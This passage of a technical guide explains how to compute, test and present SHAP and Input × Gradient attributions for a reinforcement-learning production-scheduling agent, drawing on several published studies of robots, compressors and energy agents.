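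Explaining the predicted return and explaining the actual return can produce completely different attributions. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square has an attribution of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row and the player has to block, the largest attributions for the actual return go to the opponent's two squares, because a player who couldn't see them might lose.

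According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which forecasts the return. This explains the forecast, and may mislead anyone who reads it as a reason for the agent's behaviour. This could happen at the factory, because an agent trained with PPO normally comes with a second network that forecasts the return. An engineer who loaded that network by mistake would get a plausible chart of the features that signal a difficult week, and the planner would take them for the reasons behind the changeover.

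Explaining behaviour is the right default for the planner. The actual return is worth explaining after something has gone wrong, and the factory's simulator makes this possible. The engineer hides some features for one decision, lets the agent choose using the remaining features, and restores full information for the rest of the week. If the agent might then pick a type that the line no longer needs, the engineer sets that type's probability to zero and rescales the others. The result could show that a feature caused the switch to product 8 but didn't affect the week's idle time, which the behaviour values alone can't show.

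### Many actions and many moments

With eight possible products, each feature has eight attributions, one for each product's probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a feature's eight Shapley values always add up to 0. If a feature makes product 8 more likely, it lowers the combined probability of the other products by the same amount.

Robots complicate attribution further because they perform several actions at once. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated robots with up to eight motors. Each motor has its own set of SHAP values, so a feature can matter for one motor but not another. In a swimming robot with two joints, for example, the sideways speed of the robot's tip strongly affected one joint's motor but hardly affected the other's. To get one importance figure per feature, the paper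 averages the absolute SHAP values over many states, divides by the standard deviation of the motor's action so that strong motors don't dominate, and averages over the motors.

A global chart of feature contributions has to average their absolute values. Beechey and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a feature's signed contributions to an action's probability average exactly zero over the states the agent visits. The baseline is the average behaviour, so deviations from it cancel out, and a chart of signed averages would show zero for every feature.

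For the same reason, routine decisions have small attributions. Qian and colleagues trained one agent that took the same action throughout its games of Ms. Pac-Man, and its SHAP values were negligible because there was no deviation to explain. At the factory, the agent chose product 5 in over 60% of the recorded decisions and product 8 in about 13%. If those shares are the base values and the agent is 95% sure in both cases, the features have to account for at most 35 percentage points for product 5 but about 82 for product 8. A planner who compares the two charts might conclude that the agent had weak reasons for choosing product 5, when the attributions are small because the agent usually chooses it.

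Engineers often calculate SHAP values for every state of an episode, which Saulières describes as the usual way to get from single decisions to a whole policy. Engelhardt and colleagues warn that a jump from a strongly positive to a strongly negative SHAP value in such a sequence does not necessarily mean the feature's role has changed. In their swimming robot, the motor's action swings between extremes, and because SHAP values must add up to the action, the values of influential features swing with it. The sideways speed of the tip was important throughout, even though its SHAP values swung in this way.

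A jump in attributions can also come from the explanation method. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tested DeepSHAP on recordings of brain activity and found large changes in attribution between neighbouring time windows, even though the signal changed smoothly and the model's output could remain stable. Before interpreting a jump, it makes sense to check whether the agent's probabilities jumped too. If they didn't, and the state hardly changed, the explanation is probably unreliable at that point.

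### How much background data is enough

Engelhardt and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on six control tasks with 8 to 27 features: a lunar lander and five walking, hopping or swimming robots. They recorded ten episodes of each trained agent, usually 10,000 states. They reduced these states to background sets of 1 to 1,000 rows by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and uses the centre of each group. They then explained 1,000 states with each set and measured how far the SHAP values differed from those with 1,000 rows.

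With random sampling, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rows, so four times as many rows halved it. Clustering gave smaller errors for the same number of rows. Based on the fitted curves for the swimming robot, 10 cluster centres are about as accurate as 100 random rows. For the four-legged robot, the largest of the six, clustering only halved the error. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, compared with hours for the SHAP calculation.

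Five rows were already enough by the study's criterion, which requires the error to be well below the normal spread of the SHAP values. That criterion is lenient for a planner's chart, where a moderate error could swap the order of the second and third features. The reference values also come from KernelSHAP, so the experiment shows how quickly the method converges, not whether it converges to the right answer.

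The result is still useful for the factory. Reducing the background from 100 rows to 20 would cut the number of model runs to a fifth, although the computing time may fall by much less. For the four-legged robot, explanations with 1,000 rows took only a few times as long as those with one. But ordinary clustering doesn't suit the last-product flags, because the centre of a group might have 0.6 for product 5 and 0.4 for product 8. The engineer can avoid this by using the recorded state closest to each centre.

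### Important features and good results

The features with the largest SHAP values may not be the ones the agent most needs to do well. Engelhardt and colleagues tested this by replacing one feature at a time with its average and running the agent for 100 episodes. If SHAP values reflect how much the agent needs each feature, replacing a feature with a larger SHAP value should lower the return more, so the correlation between SHAP value and return should be close to −1.

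| Task | Correlation between importance and return without the feature |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | −0.69 |
| Four-legged robot ("Ant") | −0.56 |
| Running robot ("HalfCheetah") | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | −0.04 |

The hopper failed almost completely whichever feature was missing, including those with low importance. New agents trained without one of these features usually recovered most of the normal return, so most of the features weren't essential to the task, but the original agent had come to rely on all of them. In the other tasks, too, the worst surprises occurred when a robot fell over after losing a feature that had seemed minor. Hiding several unimportant features together often caused a complete breakdown.

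Engelhardt and colleagues do not settle on a cause but suspect that interactions between features contribute. A simpler partial explanation may be that their SHAP values concern the agent's actions, while the test measures its return, and the road-sign example shows that these can differ. A small correction to a motor can decide whether the robot stays upright. Likewise, a low average attribution at the factory is no reason to remove a feature from the agent's inputs, because the feature may matter only in the few hours when a station is about to stop.

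### Train a network to estimate the values

An exact explanation, as Beechey and colleagues define it, requires an average over all states for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) replace this calculation with FastSVERL, which trains two additional networks. One learns to predict the agent's behaviour when some features are hidden, and the other uses those predictions to learn the Shapley values. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network.

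The main tests of the method used versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The smallest has 8 features and 53 states, few enough to calculate exact values, and the mean squared error against them fell below 0.01. The largest has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. There, the first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million, almost the same as for a version with 24 features and several thousand times fewer states. In a variant without the first network, each hidden-feature prediction comes from one randomly drawn state that matches the known features. This variant halved total training time in the small game and improved accuracy.

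FastSVERL can also update its explanations while an agent is still learning. When the explanation networks got one or two updates per agent update, their error rose sharply whenever the agent's behaviour changed quickly. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

Nobody can calculate the exact values for the large games, so the evidence there is that training converged and a sample explanation looked sensible. Even in the small game, a mean squared error of 0.01 would allow typical errors of up to 0.1, which would be too large when explaining a probability if the attributions were themselves around 0.1. The scheduling agent's 33 features are within the range tested, but most are continuous, and Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states remain an unsolved difficulty because recorded experience covers them thinly. For a small network and one planner, running KernelSHAP overnight is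 less trouble.

### Correlated features

Step 2 of KernelSHAP fills in the absent features from the background data, which can create impossible states. If the station made product 5 last and a background row comes from a moment after product 8, some coalitions keep the 1 in the flag for product 5 and take a 1 from the background for product 8. The agent then receives a state in which both products were the last one made. In other coalitions, neither flag is 1, so the state has no last product. The network still returns probabilities for these states, although it was never trained on anything like them, and KernelSHAP uses those probabilities in the attributions just as it uses the probabilities for real states.

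The other features have the same problem, less obviously. A full buffer of product 8 rarely occurs with high uncovered demand for it, but KernelSHAP combines the two anyway. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using an average over states that match the known features, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. DeepSHAP makes the same assumption.

Researchers have proposed three ways to fill in absent features:

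- The **marginal** variant draws them from the background data without regard to the known features. KernelSHAP does this.
- The **conditional** variant draws them only from states that share the known features' values.
- The **causal** variant works out what the absent features would be if somebody set the known ones to their values.

To see how the answers differ in a simplified case, suppose that a shortage of product 8 in the buffer always causes an equal amount of uncovered demand, and that both are 1 today and 0 on average. Suppose also that the network's score equals one of these features and ignores the other.

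| Variant | Score equals demand | Score equals shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Demand 1, shortage 0 | Demand 0, shortage 1 |
| Conditional | Demand 0.5, shortage 0.5 | Demand 0.5, shortage 0.5 |
| Causal | Demand 0.5, shortage 0.5 | Demand 0, shortage 1 |

Marginal values show which inputs the network uses. Conditional values show which information would help someone predict the decision. Here, demand and shortage are equally informative. Causal values show which changes in the plant would influence the decision. Refilling the buffer would change the score in both cases, but a change in demand alone wouldn't refill the buffer.

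Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional variant because an agent's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. The main argument for the marginal variant is that it always gives an unused feature zero credit. They reply that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so truly unused features are rare. This isn't entirely convincing, because in their own example the vehicle follows the arrow on the sign and ignores the distance, yet the conditional values give both the same credit. Those values would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, so the marginal variant is better for that purpose. The conditional variant is also hard to compute from the factory's 103 recorded decisions, since hardly any two share the same buffer figures.

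Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared KernelSHAP with a causal version on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy. The policy receives eight features, including three joint angles and the gripper's horizontal and vertical distance from the lever. The joint angles determine the gripper's position, so the angles and distances carry much of the same information. While the arm was pushing the lever, KernelSHAP attributed more to the distances, and the causal version attributed more to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues consider the causal result more intuitive because the policy moves the joints directly, but they didn't test this with users.

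The causal version needs the features ordered from causes to effects, and the software allowed only a single chain. The lever's target angle therefore had to go somewhere in the chain, although it neither affects nor depends on the other features. An engineer at the factory could order most of the features from knowledge of the production line, but would have to make similar compromises.

Even with the best variant, attributions don't give a causal account of the agent's reasoning, and they are easy to over-interpret. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the values for two coordinates of a simulated taxi and still found an interpretation that seemed to make sense.

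For the scheduling agent, the engineer can avoid the worst of the impossible states by treating the eight last-product flags as one feature, so that KernelSHAP always replaces them together. The engineer can also group the three figures for each product (demand for 24 hours, demand for the rest of the period and buffer duration). This leaves ten features: one for each product, one for the buffer's fill level and one for the last product made. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so the engineer can evaluate all of them without sampling.

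Grouping also avoids having to divide the credit for an interaction between the grouped features. In the example at the start, demand and shortage together get 4 points and the flag gets 1, so nobody has to explain to a planner why each half of "needed and nearly out of stock" is worth 2. The planner no longer sees separate figures for demand and shortage, but the current demand and buffer levels can appear beside the total. Some unrealistic states remain, because the fill level depends on the buffers of all eight products. The engineer can recalculate the fill level from the mixed product figures each time, if the simulator provides the number of units behind each duration.

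## Check the attributions against domain knowledge

Engineers have to check SHAP's attributions for the switch from product 5 to product 8 indirectly, against what the plant's experts know, how the agent behaves and the results of other methods. They can't look up the correct attributions because they can't read the network's reasons directly.

Two industrial studies checked attributions in different ways. Fischer and colleagues wrote down what a sensible scheduling agent should respond to and compared the attributions with those expectations. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that controls air compressors. They also gave it invented situations and recorded how it responded.

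### Write down the expectations first

Fischer and colleagues complain that explanation methods often rest on pictures or single examples, and that nobody tries to refute them. They therefore took a general workflow for explainable AI in business, by Tchuente and colleagues, and adapted it:

1. Obtain the trained network, or the best available stand-in.
2. Write hypotheses about the agent's behaviour, using domain knowledge, the reward function and simple statistics of the recorded decisions.
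3. Choose explanation methods and compute the attributions.
4. Compare the attributions with the hypotheses.
5. Investigate any mismatch, and repeat the comparison regularly after launch.

If the attributions match, planners receive the hypotheses as the explanation. If they match only partly, the team looks at the production data. If a hypothesis left something out, the team revises it and tests it again, preferably on new data. If the attributions still contradict what the experts know, the team checks whether the method suits the problem and tries another. Fischer and colleagues suspect the agent itself only if the mismatch remains after that.

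The recording of 103 decisions (113 in one figure caption) had 35 columns for the states and actions. The agent made the products in the order 5, 8, 7, 5, 1, 5, 8, sometimes making many lots of one product before switching, so the recording contains only six switches.

The two main hypotheses correspond to the two aims in the reward:

- **Criticality:** High uncovered demand or a short buffer duration speaks for making a product. If another product is more critical, the agent should switch to it.
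- **Setup effort:** Having just made a product speaks for making it again.

Fischer and colleagues also expected small attributions for products that the agent never made.

| Product | DeepSHAP | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most lots) | Fits both hypotheses, with a few outliers | Fits both |
| 8 (13 lots) | Fits criticality; fits setup effort mainly in reverse, as not having just made product 8 speaks against it | Fits criticality; doesn't fully fit setup effort |
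| 1 | Fits both | Fits both |
| 7 (fewest lots) | Fits each hypothesis in one direction only | Fits criticality weakly; doesn't confirm setup effort |
| 2, 4 and 6 (never made) | Mostly near zero | Near zero |
| 3 (never made) | Mostly near zero | Values up to 0.066 |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses more often and suited their data better. They consider the Input × Gradient values for product 8 too low to support a firm conclusion. But the largest of these, −0.178 for the product's own buffer duration, is slightly larger in magnitude than any value for product 5, where they accept both hypotheses. The stronger reason for caution is that the agent made only 13 lots of product 8, in two runs.

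Product 3 is more puzzling. A feature's Input × Gradient values, like its Shapley values, must sum to zero across the eight products, and the published figures roughly do. The feature for having just made product 1 contributed +0.078 to product 1 and −0.066 to product 3, while its values for the other products were too small to make their top-ten lists. The probability product 1 gained therefore came mostly from product 3. This suggests that product 3 was the network's main alternative after a production lot of product 1, although the recording shows no uncovered demand for product 3 at any point.

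The original agent's mask should have ruled product 3 out. This supports the earlier suspicion that the copied network lacked the mask. If it did, some of the attributions describe a choice the real agent never had. An engineer can check this by printing the copied network's probabilities for product 3.

### Can the hypotheses fail?

Fischer and colleagues say that their workflow makes explanations falsifiable, which requires that some possible result count against the hypotheses. For many of the features, it is hard to think of one. For example, if having just made product 5 raises its chance of being next, this supports the setup hypothesis, but if it lowers the chance, the explanation is that another product had become critical.

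A fuller buffer can also count for or against making more of a product. Fischer and colleagues repeated the analysis on a different week, in which the agent made 37 lots of product 4 and 30 of product 5. In the DeepSHAP results, a fuller buffer of product 4 seemed to increase the agent's tendency to make more of it, which contradicts the criticality hypothesis. They explain this by setup effort, since 36 of the 37 lots formed one uninterrupted run and hardly any other product was in demand. That may well be correct, but the opposite result would have fitted the criticality hypothesis.

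The study also treats opposite attributions as matching the order of production. In the first recording, the agent made product 1 only directly after product 5, and having just made product 5 counted in favor of product 1. Both runs of product 8 also came directly after product 5, but having just made product 5 counted against product 8.

This is difficult partly because the two hypotheses often predict the same choice. To illustrate setup effort, Fischer and colleagues list four decisions to continue with product 5. But the criticality of product 5 was between 0.73 and 0.89 during those decisions, so an agent that ignored setup effort might also have continued with it.

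To make the hypotheses refutable, the team has to calculate the criticality of every product at every decision, and fix its predictions before it sees the attributions. For example:

- If no other product has a criticality above 0.5, having just made the current product must speak for making it again.
- If the agent switches, the new product must be more critical than the old one, and its demand or buffer duration must be among the three largest reasons for the switch.

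The planners should choose the actual thresholds. Under the first rule, a negative value at a quiet time counts as a failure, and nobody can explain it away by pointing to a shortage elsewhere. The first half of the second rule concerns only the agent's behaviour, so the team can test it without attributions.

Six switches are too few for such a test, so the engineer should simulate many more weeks. New weeks would also avoid circular testing, because Fischer and colleagues drew their hypotheses partly from the same recording they used to test them.

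### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Passing even a stricter test mainly shows that the attributions are plausible, meaning that they look right to people who know the domain. A faithful explanation, by contrast, reflects what the model computes. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) credit this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who found that researchers often confuse the two.

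At the factory, the buffer of product 8 usually runs low when uncovered demand for that product is high. Suppose the network relies entirely on demand, but the explanation attributes its decisions to the buffer. Every planner would accept that explanation. The error would matter if a data fault set the demand figure to zero while the buffer was nearly empty, because the agent would not respond to the low buffer as the planner expected.

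A faithful explanation can also look wrong because the agent is relying on something silly. That flaw is the most useful thing an explanation can reveal, but a team that is too confident in its experts will dismiss it as a fault in the method. The workflow makes this more likely because the team revises its hypotheses and questions the method before it questions the agent.

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained a decision tree to imitate an agent that controls the battery of an office building with solar panels, in order to explain the agent's decisions. The tree's rules make sense. It discharges the battery if it is more than 90% full, and otherwise considers factors such as the current price and the price forecast. But when the tree controlled the battery, it gained only 29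 euros over the existing controller, compared with 568 for the agent. Some of the shortfall may come from the tree's cruder actions, since it could only charge, discharge or do nothing. Even so, an expert reading the rules would have had no reason to suspect that they left out most of what made the agent profitable.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness, and they still leave it to future work in the latest version of their study, from 30 August 2024.

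### Probe the agent directly

Bezold and colleagues studied three compressors that supply a tool factory, two with variable speed and one with fixed speed. The agent receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next few five-second steps and the current level of each compressor, and decides how much air each compressor should deliver. Bezold and colleagues compared setups with one or three compressors and with one, three or five forecast steps.

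Physics gives clearer expectations here than scheduling does. Low pressure or high expected demand should increase the output, and high pressure should reduce it. If an attribution for pressure had the wrong sign, no alternative hypothesis could justify it.

Bezold and colleagues checked the agent in three ways:

1. **Input sweeps:** They fixed the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the agent's output.
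2. **Gradients:** They computed how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, averaged over 800 random states.
3. **SHAP:** They explained 120 test states, using 1,024 random states as background data.

In the sweeps, the agent raised its output as demand grew, particularly at lower pressure. The response was smooth with one compressor but had steps with three, much as a human operator would switch on another machine when demand passed a threshold. Pressure was the most important input for both gradients and SHAP, and the first forecast value usually came second. The SHAP values for pressure were strongly positive when pressure was low and strongly negative when it was high.

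The agent also held the pressure lower than the factory's existing controller did, saving about 4% of the energy. This figure comes from one representative day of recorded demand, not from live operation.

The sweeps are the most convincing of the three checks because they show the agent's responses without relying on a theory of how to divide credit among features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) supports this preference. It proves that for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, methods whose attributions add up to the output and combine linearly, as SHAP's do, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Running the model repeatedly can do better once the question is concrete.

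For example, suppose a score depends on a single feature and is 0 at the baseline and 1 today. The feature's attribution is 1, whatever the score does between those points or beyond them. If the feature rises a little further, the score may rise or fall, and the attribution is the same in both cases. A planner who reads it as "more of this would make product 8 more likely" could therefore be wrong. A sweep over the feature's values would show which way the score moves.

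At the factory, the engineer could start from the state just before the switch and raise the buffer duration of product 8 in small steps, adjusting demand and fill level to match. The probability of product 8 should fall steadily. But a sweep covers only a few features at a time. The compressor agent had at most seven inputs for three forecast steps, whereas the scheduling agent's 33 features form 528 pairs. Attributions can help the engineer decide which features to sweep.

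The compressor agent's network has a recurrent memory component, so its response can depend on earlier states as well as the current one. A sweep over isolated states doesn't test this dependence, so the engineer should also replay longer sequences.

### Three results that need a second look

In the setup with three compressors and three forecast steps, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels. Bezold and colleagues suspect that interactions between inputs explain the difference. A simpler possible reason is that the gradient measures the effect of a small, equal change in each input, whereas a SHAP value also depends on how far the input is from its usual value. Even in a linear model, an input with a small gradient and a wide range can therefore rank low by gradient and high by SHAP.

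The second result comes from an agent trained for only five iterations in the same setup. SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 first, ahead of pressure. Bezold and colleagues take this as a sign that attributions are informative only once an agent has learned something sensible. But the agent may really have been responding mostly to compressor 1, in which case the strange ranking counts in SHAP's favour because it exposed a bad policy. The same input still ranked above the forecast after full training, which would also be worth investigating.

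The third problem is that the SHAP values explain the sum of all the compressors' outputs. Suppose a high level on compressor 1 makes the agent lower compressor 1 by 0.3 and raise compressor 2 by 0.3. The sum doesn't change, so the attribution is zero, although the input has changed what both machines do. Bezold and colleagues conclude that compressor levels play a secondary role, but part of that finding could come from using the sum, which hides any shifting of load between machines. Separate attributions for each compressor would show whether it does, and would also show an operator which machine is affected.

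### Tests of faithfulness

The tests for faithfulness don't require an expert's opinion, but each has a weakness, so it makes sense to use several. Qing and colleagues report that explainable reinforcement learning has no standard criteria for evaluating explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

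If an explanation names the right features, masking them (replacing them with ordinary values) should change the decision more than masking others. For the switch to product 8, the engineer can mask the top three features, record how much the product's probability falls, and compare that with the fall after masking three features picked at random. But masking can create impossible states, so the probability may fall even if the features didn't matter.

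A stricter version, called infidelity, also checks the size of the change:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum of the masked features' attributions. In the earlier made-up score, 4 × demand × shortage + last-product flag, all three features are 1 today and 0 at the baseline. The Shapley values were 2, 2 and 1, and the Input × Gradient values were 4, 4 and 1.

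| Features removed | Actual fall in the score | Shapley prediction | Input × Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shortage | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Demand and shortage | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If the engineer tests faithfulness by removing one feature at a time, Input × Gradient scores perfectly and the Shapley values do not. Removing demand and shortage together reverses the result. A claim that one method is "more faithful" therefore means little without a description of what the test changed.

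Attributions should be stable, meaning that they should barely change when a small change to the state, such as a few units in the buffer, hardly affects the agent's probabilities. Gradient methods can fail this test because the gradients of many networks change abruptly between regions of inputs. Averaging the attributions over several slightly altered states helps. Stability alone is weak evidence that the attributions are right, because a method that returned the same chart for every state would also be stable.

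**Randomised models.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several explanation methods produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised or partly trained network and comparing the results. The paper likens the problem to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

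The scheduling study lacks a comparison with networks that have random weights. Suppose the team predicts the signs of 20 attributions, and the trained agent matches 15. If networks with random weights match 13 on average, the hypotheses are too easy to satisfy. Sarpong and Commey report that Input × Gradient passed the original randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because attributions can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses its inputs.

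An engineer can also test a method on a model whose workings are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small purpose-built networks. In one of them, two features conflict and push the gradients inside the network to zero. Gradient methods gave neither feature any credit, while a method that samples Shapley values did well. The tests also showed that Captum, one of the two toolkits in the scheduling study, implements DeepLIFT differently from its original design, so a method's name is not a reliable guide to what the software calculates.

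For the factory, a good test model would be a rule that always picks the most critical product, for which only demand and buffer duration should receive credit. A linear model is even simpler. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the fact that, on a linear model, SHAP equals the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline if both use the same baseline. If the engineer's code gives different values for the two on a linear model with the same baseline, it contains a mistake.

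**Removal and retraining.** To avoid the impossible states that masking creates, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the supposedly important features and training a new model without them. Butt and colleagues did something similar with their battery agents, removing one feature at a time. Without the battery's state of charge, their best agent went from a gain of 568 to a loss of 294. Removing humidity cut its gain to about 33 but raised another agent's from 223 to 342, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the training run. Checking this would take several runs per feature. A new agent may also manage without a feature that the current one relies on, as the one-legged hopper showed.

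Butt and colleagues chose this approach because they consider SHAP too unstable for reinforcement learning. They argue that a policy depends on sequences of states and actions, not on independent features, but they don't test SHAP on their agents. Their argument is a good reason not to explain a whole week with SHAP, but it is weaker for a single decision, where the policy calculates its action from one list of inputs.

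### When two methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

Often the methods are simply answering different questions, so Sarpong and Commey suggest a series of checks before anyone draws conclusions:

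1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and group the features in the same way.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Run each method with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. Treat the disagreement as real only if it remains.

The scheduling study fails the second check. Fischer and colleagues discuss ten features from the DeepSHAP chart for product 5, but only five are in the top ten for Input × Gradient. Three of the other five are flags that indicate whether product 1, 7 or 8 was just made, and Input × Gradient assigns a flag zero attribution whenever its value is 0.

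In the opposite case, the demand for product 5 over the rest of the period ranks fourth under Input × Gradient (+0.08) but isn't in DeepSHAP's top ten. This feature averages exactly 1 in the recording, which suggests that it never changed. If so, DeepSHAP has no difference from the background to explain, while Input × Gradient compares the value with zero. The methods disagree about these features because their baselines differ, and neither result reveals a fault in the agent.

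Another common cause is saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect, so increasing it slightly changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey use the example score 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the score rises by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so Input × Gradient assigns the feature almost no importance. Saturation may also have occurred in the second week of the scheduling study, when the largest Input × Gradient value for product 4 was about 0.000000004, although the agent made 37 lots of it.

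Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they don't share a weakness. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP both mix values from different states, so they can give the same wrong answer. When methods disagree about a feature, varying that feature across its range and checking the model's output is a better way to resolve the disagreement than adding a third attribution method.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What to do |
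|---|---|
| A positive and a negative attribution would both support the hypothesis | Calculate the criticality of every product and fix the expected sign for each decision in advance |
| Every surprising value gets its own explanation afterwards | Turn the explanation into a prediction and test it on newly simulated weeks |
| An action that should be impossible has sizeable attributions | Check whether the explained network includes the mask |
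| An action the agent often takes has attributions close to zero | Explain the difference between two raw scores, or use SHAP with a background of states where the agent chose differently |
| Random or barely trained networks match the hypotheses almost as well | Make the hypotheses stricter, or change the method |
| Tiny changes to the state reorder the features but not the agent's probabilities | Average over nearby states, or group related features |
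| Masking the top features has no more effect than masking random ones | Withhold the explanation and check the background data and sample size |
| Two methods still rank the features differently with the same output and baseline | Sweep the disputed features and see how the agent responds |
| The experts object, but masking and sweeps support the attribution | Treat it as a possible fault in the agent and reproduce it in the simulator |

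## Present the explanation as a chart, a table or text

Once the attributions for a changeover have passed the checks, the engineer has to decide how to present them to the planner. This decision is separate from the choice of method, because SHAP and Input × Gradient both return one number per feature, which the engineer can plot, list in a table or put into words. Vouros likewise distinguishes the content of an explanation from its "surface representation".

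Fischer and colleagues plotted the DeepSHAP results and tabulated the Input × Gradient results, partly because people may benefit from more than one style of explanation. They could just as well have done the reverse. They concluded that DeepSHAP suited their data better, but some of its advantage may have come from the plots, because a plot of many decisions shows outliers that a table with one figure per feature leaves out.

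Some displays work only with certain methods. Waterfall and force plots, for example, present attributions as steps from a starting value to the model's output, so the attributions have to add up to the difference between the two. Shapley values do, but Input × Gradient values usually don't, so they are better shown in a bar chart, a table or text.

### What each form lets a reader do

| Form | What it shows | What it is good for | Main weakness |
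|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | One bar per feature, pointing right if the feature raised the output and left if it lowered it | Finding the largest influences and their direction | Doesn't show how the influences add up |
| Waterfall plot | The same bars end to end, from the base value to the output | Following the sum | The order of the bars looks meaningful |
| Force plot | Positive and negative contributions packed into one line, meeting at the output | Comparing the total for and against | Small contributions are hard to see and label |
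| Scatter plot of many decisions | One dot per decision, with the feature's value on one axis and its attribution on the other | Spotting thresholds and outliers | Doesn't explain a particular decision unless the reader can find its dot |
| Heatmap over time | One column per decision, one row per feature, and colour for the attribution | Finding when the main influences changed | Nobody can read exact values from colours |
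| Table with thresholds | Exact values, with a mark on any outside the normal range | Comparing, monitoring and testing | Slow to read |
| Sentence | A few main influences in plain words | Reading without training | Somebody has to decide what to leave out |

Suppose that the agent gives product 8 a probability of 0.95 and that its average probability for that product is 0.13. A waterfall plot starts at the average and adds or subtracts the attribution of each group of features in turn. In this example, with invented attributions, the figures for product 8 add 0.50 and those for product 5 add 0.30, which brings the total to 0.93. The last product made subtracts 0.08 and the remaining features add 0.10, so the plot ends at 0.95.

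The planner can follow this sum easily. The order of the bars does not show the order in which the agent used the features, because a Shapley value is an average over all orders. The planner may still read the chart as showing that the agent used product 8 first and the setup later.

Scatter plots and heatmaps show many decisions at once. For example, a scatter plot of product 8's buffer duration might show attributions near zero for most of the range and a steep rise once the buffer is nearly empty. The SHAP library's beeswarm plot is a more compact version of the scatter plot, with one row of dots for each feature and colours for the feature's value. A heatmap keeps the decisions in order, so a planner can see whether the same features mattered at every switch.

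### One result in three forms

For example, Fischer and colleagues report Input × Gradient figures for the action "make product 5". The four figures below summarise all the recorded decisions.

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Buffer duration of product 5 | −0.17 |
| Buffer duration of product 8 | +0.12 |
| Product 5 was the last product made | +0.10 |
| Demand for product 5 to the end of the period | +0.08 |

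As text, the explanation might read, "The agent tended to make product 5 when little of it was left in the buffer, when there was plenty of product 8, and when the station was already set up for product 5."

A bar chart would have one bar pointing left and three pointing right. The planner would immediately see that product 5's buffer had the most influence, but would probably not notice that product 8's buffer had slightly more influence than the last product made.

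The chart and the sentence can give opposite impressions of the first feature, the buffer of product 5. A planner who sees a long bar pointing left may conclude that the buffer was a reason not to make the product, and wonder why the agent made it anyway. The sentence presents a short buffer as a reason to make it. Both are correct readings of −0.17. Input × Gradient compares the buffer with an empty one, so whatever is in the buffer counts against making more. A chart for planners therefore needs a caption such as "compared with an empty buffer".

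The sentence also leaves out demand, which seems to have been constant throughout the recording. Somebody had to know this to write a good sentence, whereas software would have plotted the fourth bar anyway.

### Charts are easy to believe and numbers are easy to test

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) is the best-known criticism of visual explanations, and the source of Fischer and colleagues' demand for falsifiable explanations. Leavitt and Morcos argue that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network, whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers can also pick the pictures that suit them, even unintentionally, or see what they expect to see. Nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the models, inputs and settings that matter.

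Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any information about the network. The two often looked very similar. People also notice edges, so the maps looked sensible even when they contained little information about the network.

A bar chart of stock levels can also mislead, because a chart with the chosen product's demand and buffer on top will look right to planners for almost any agent.

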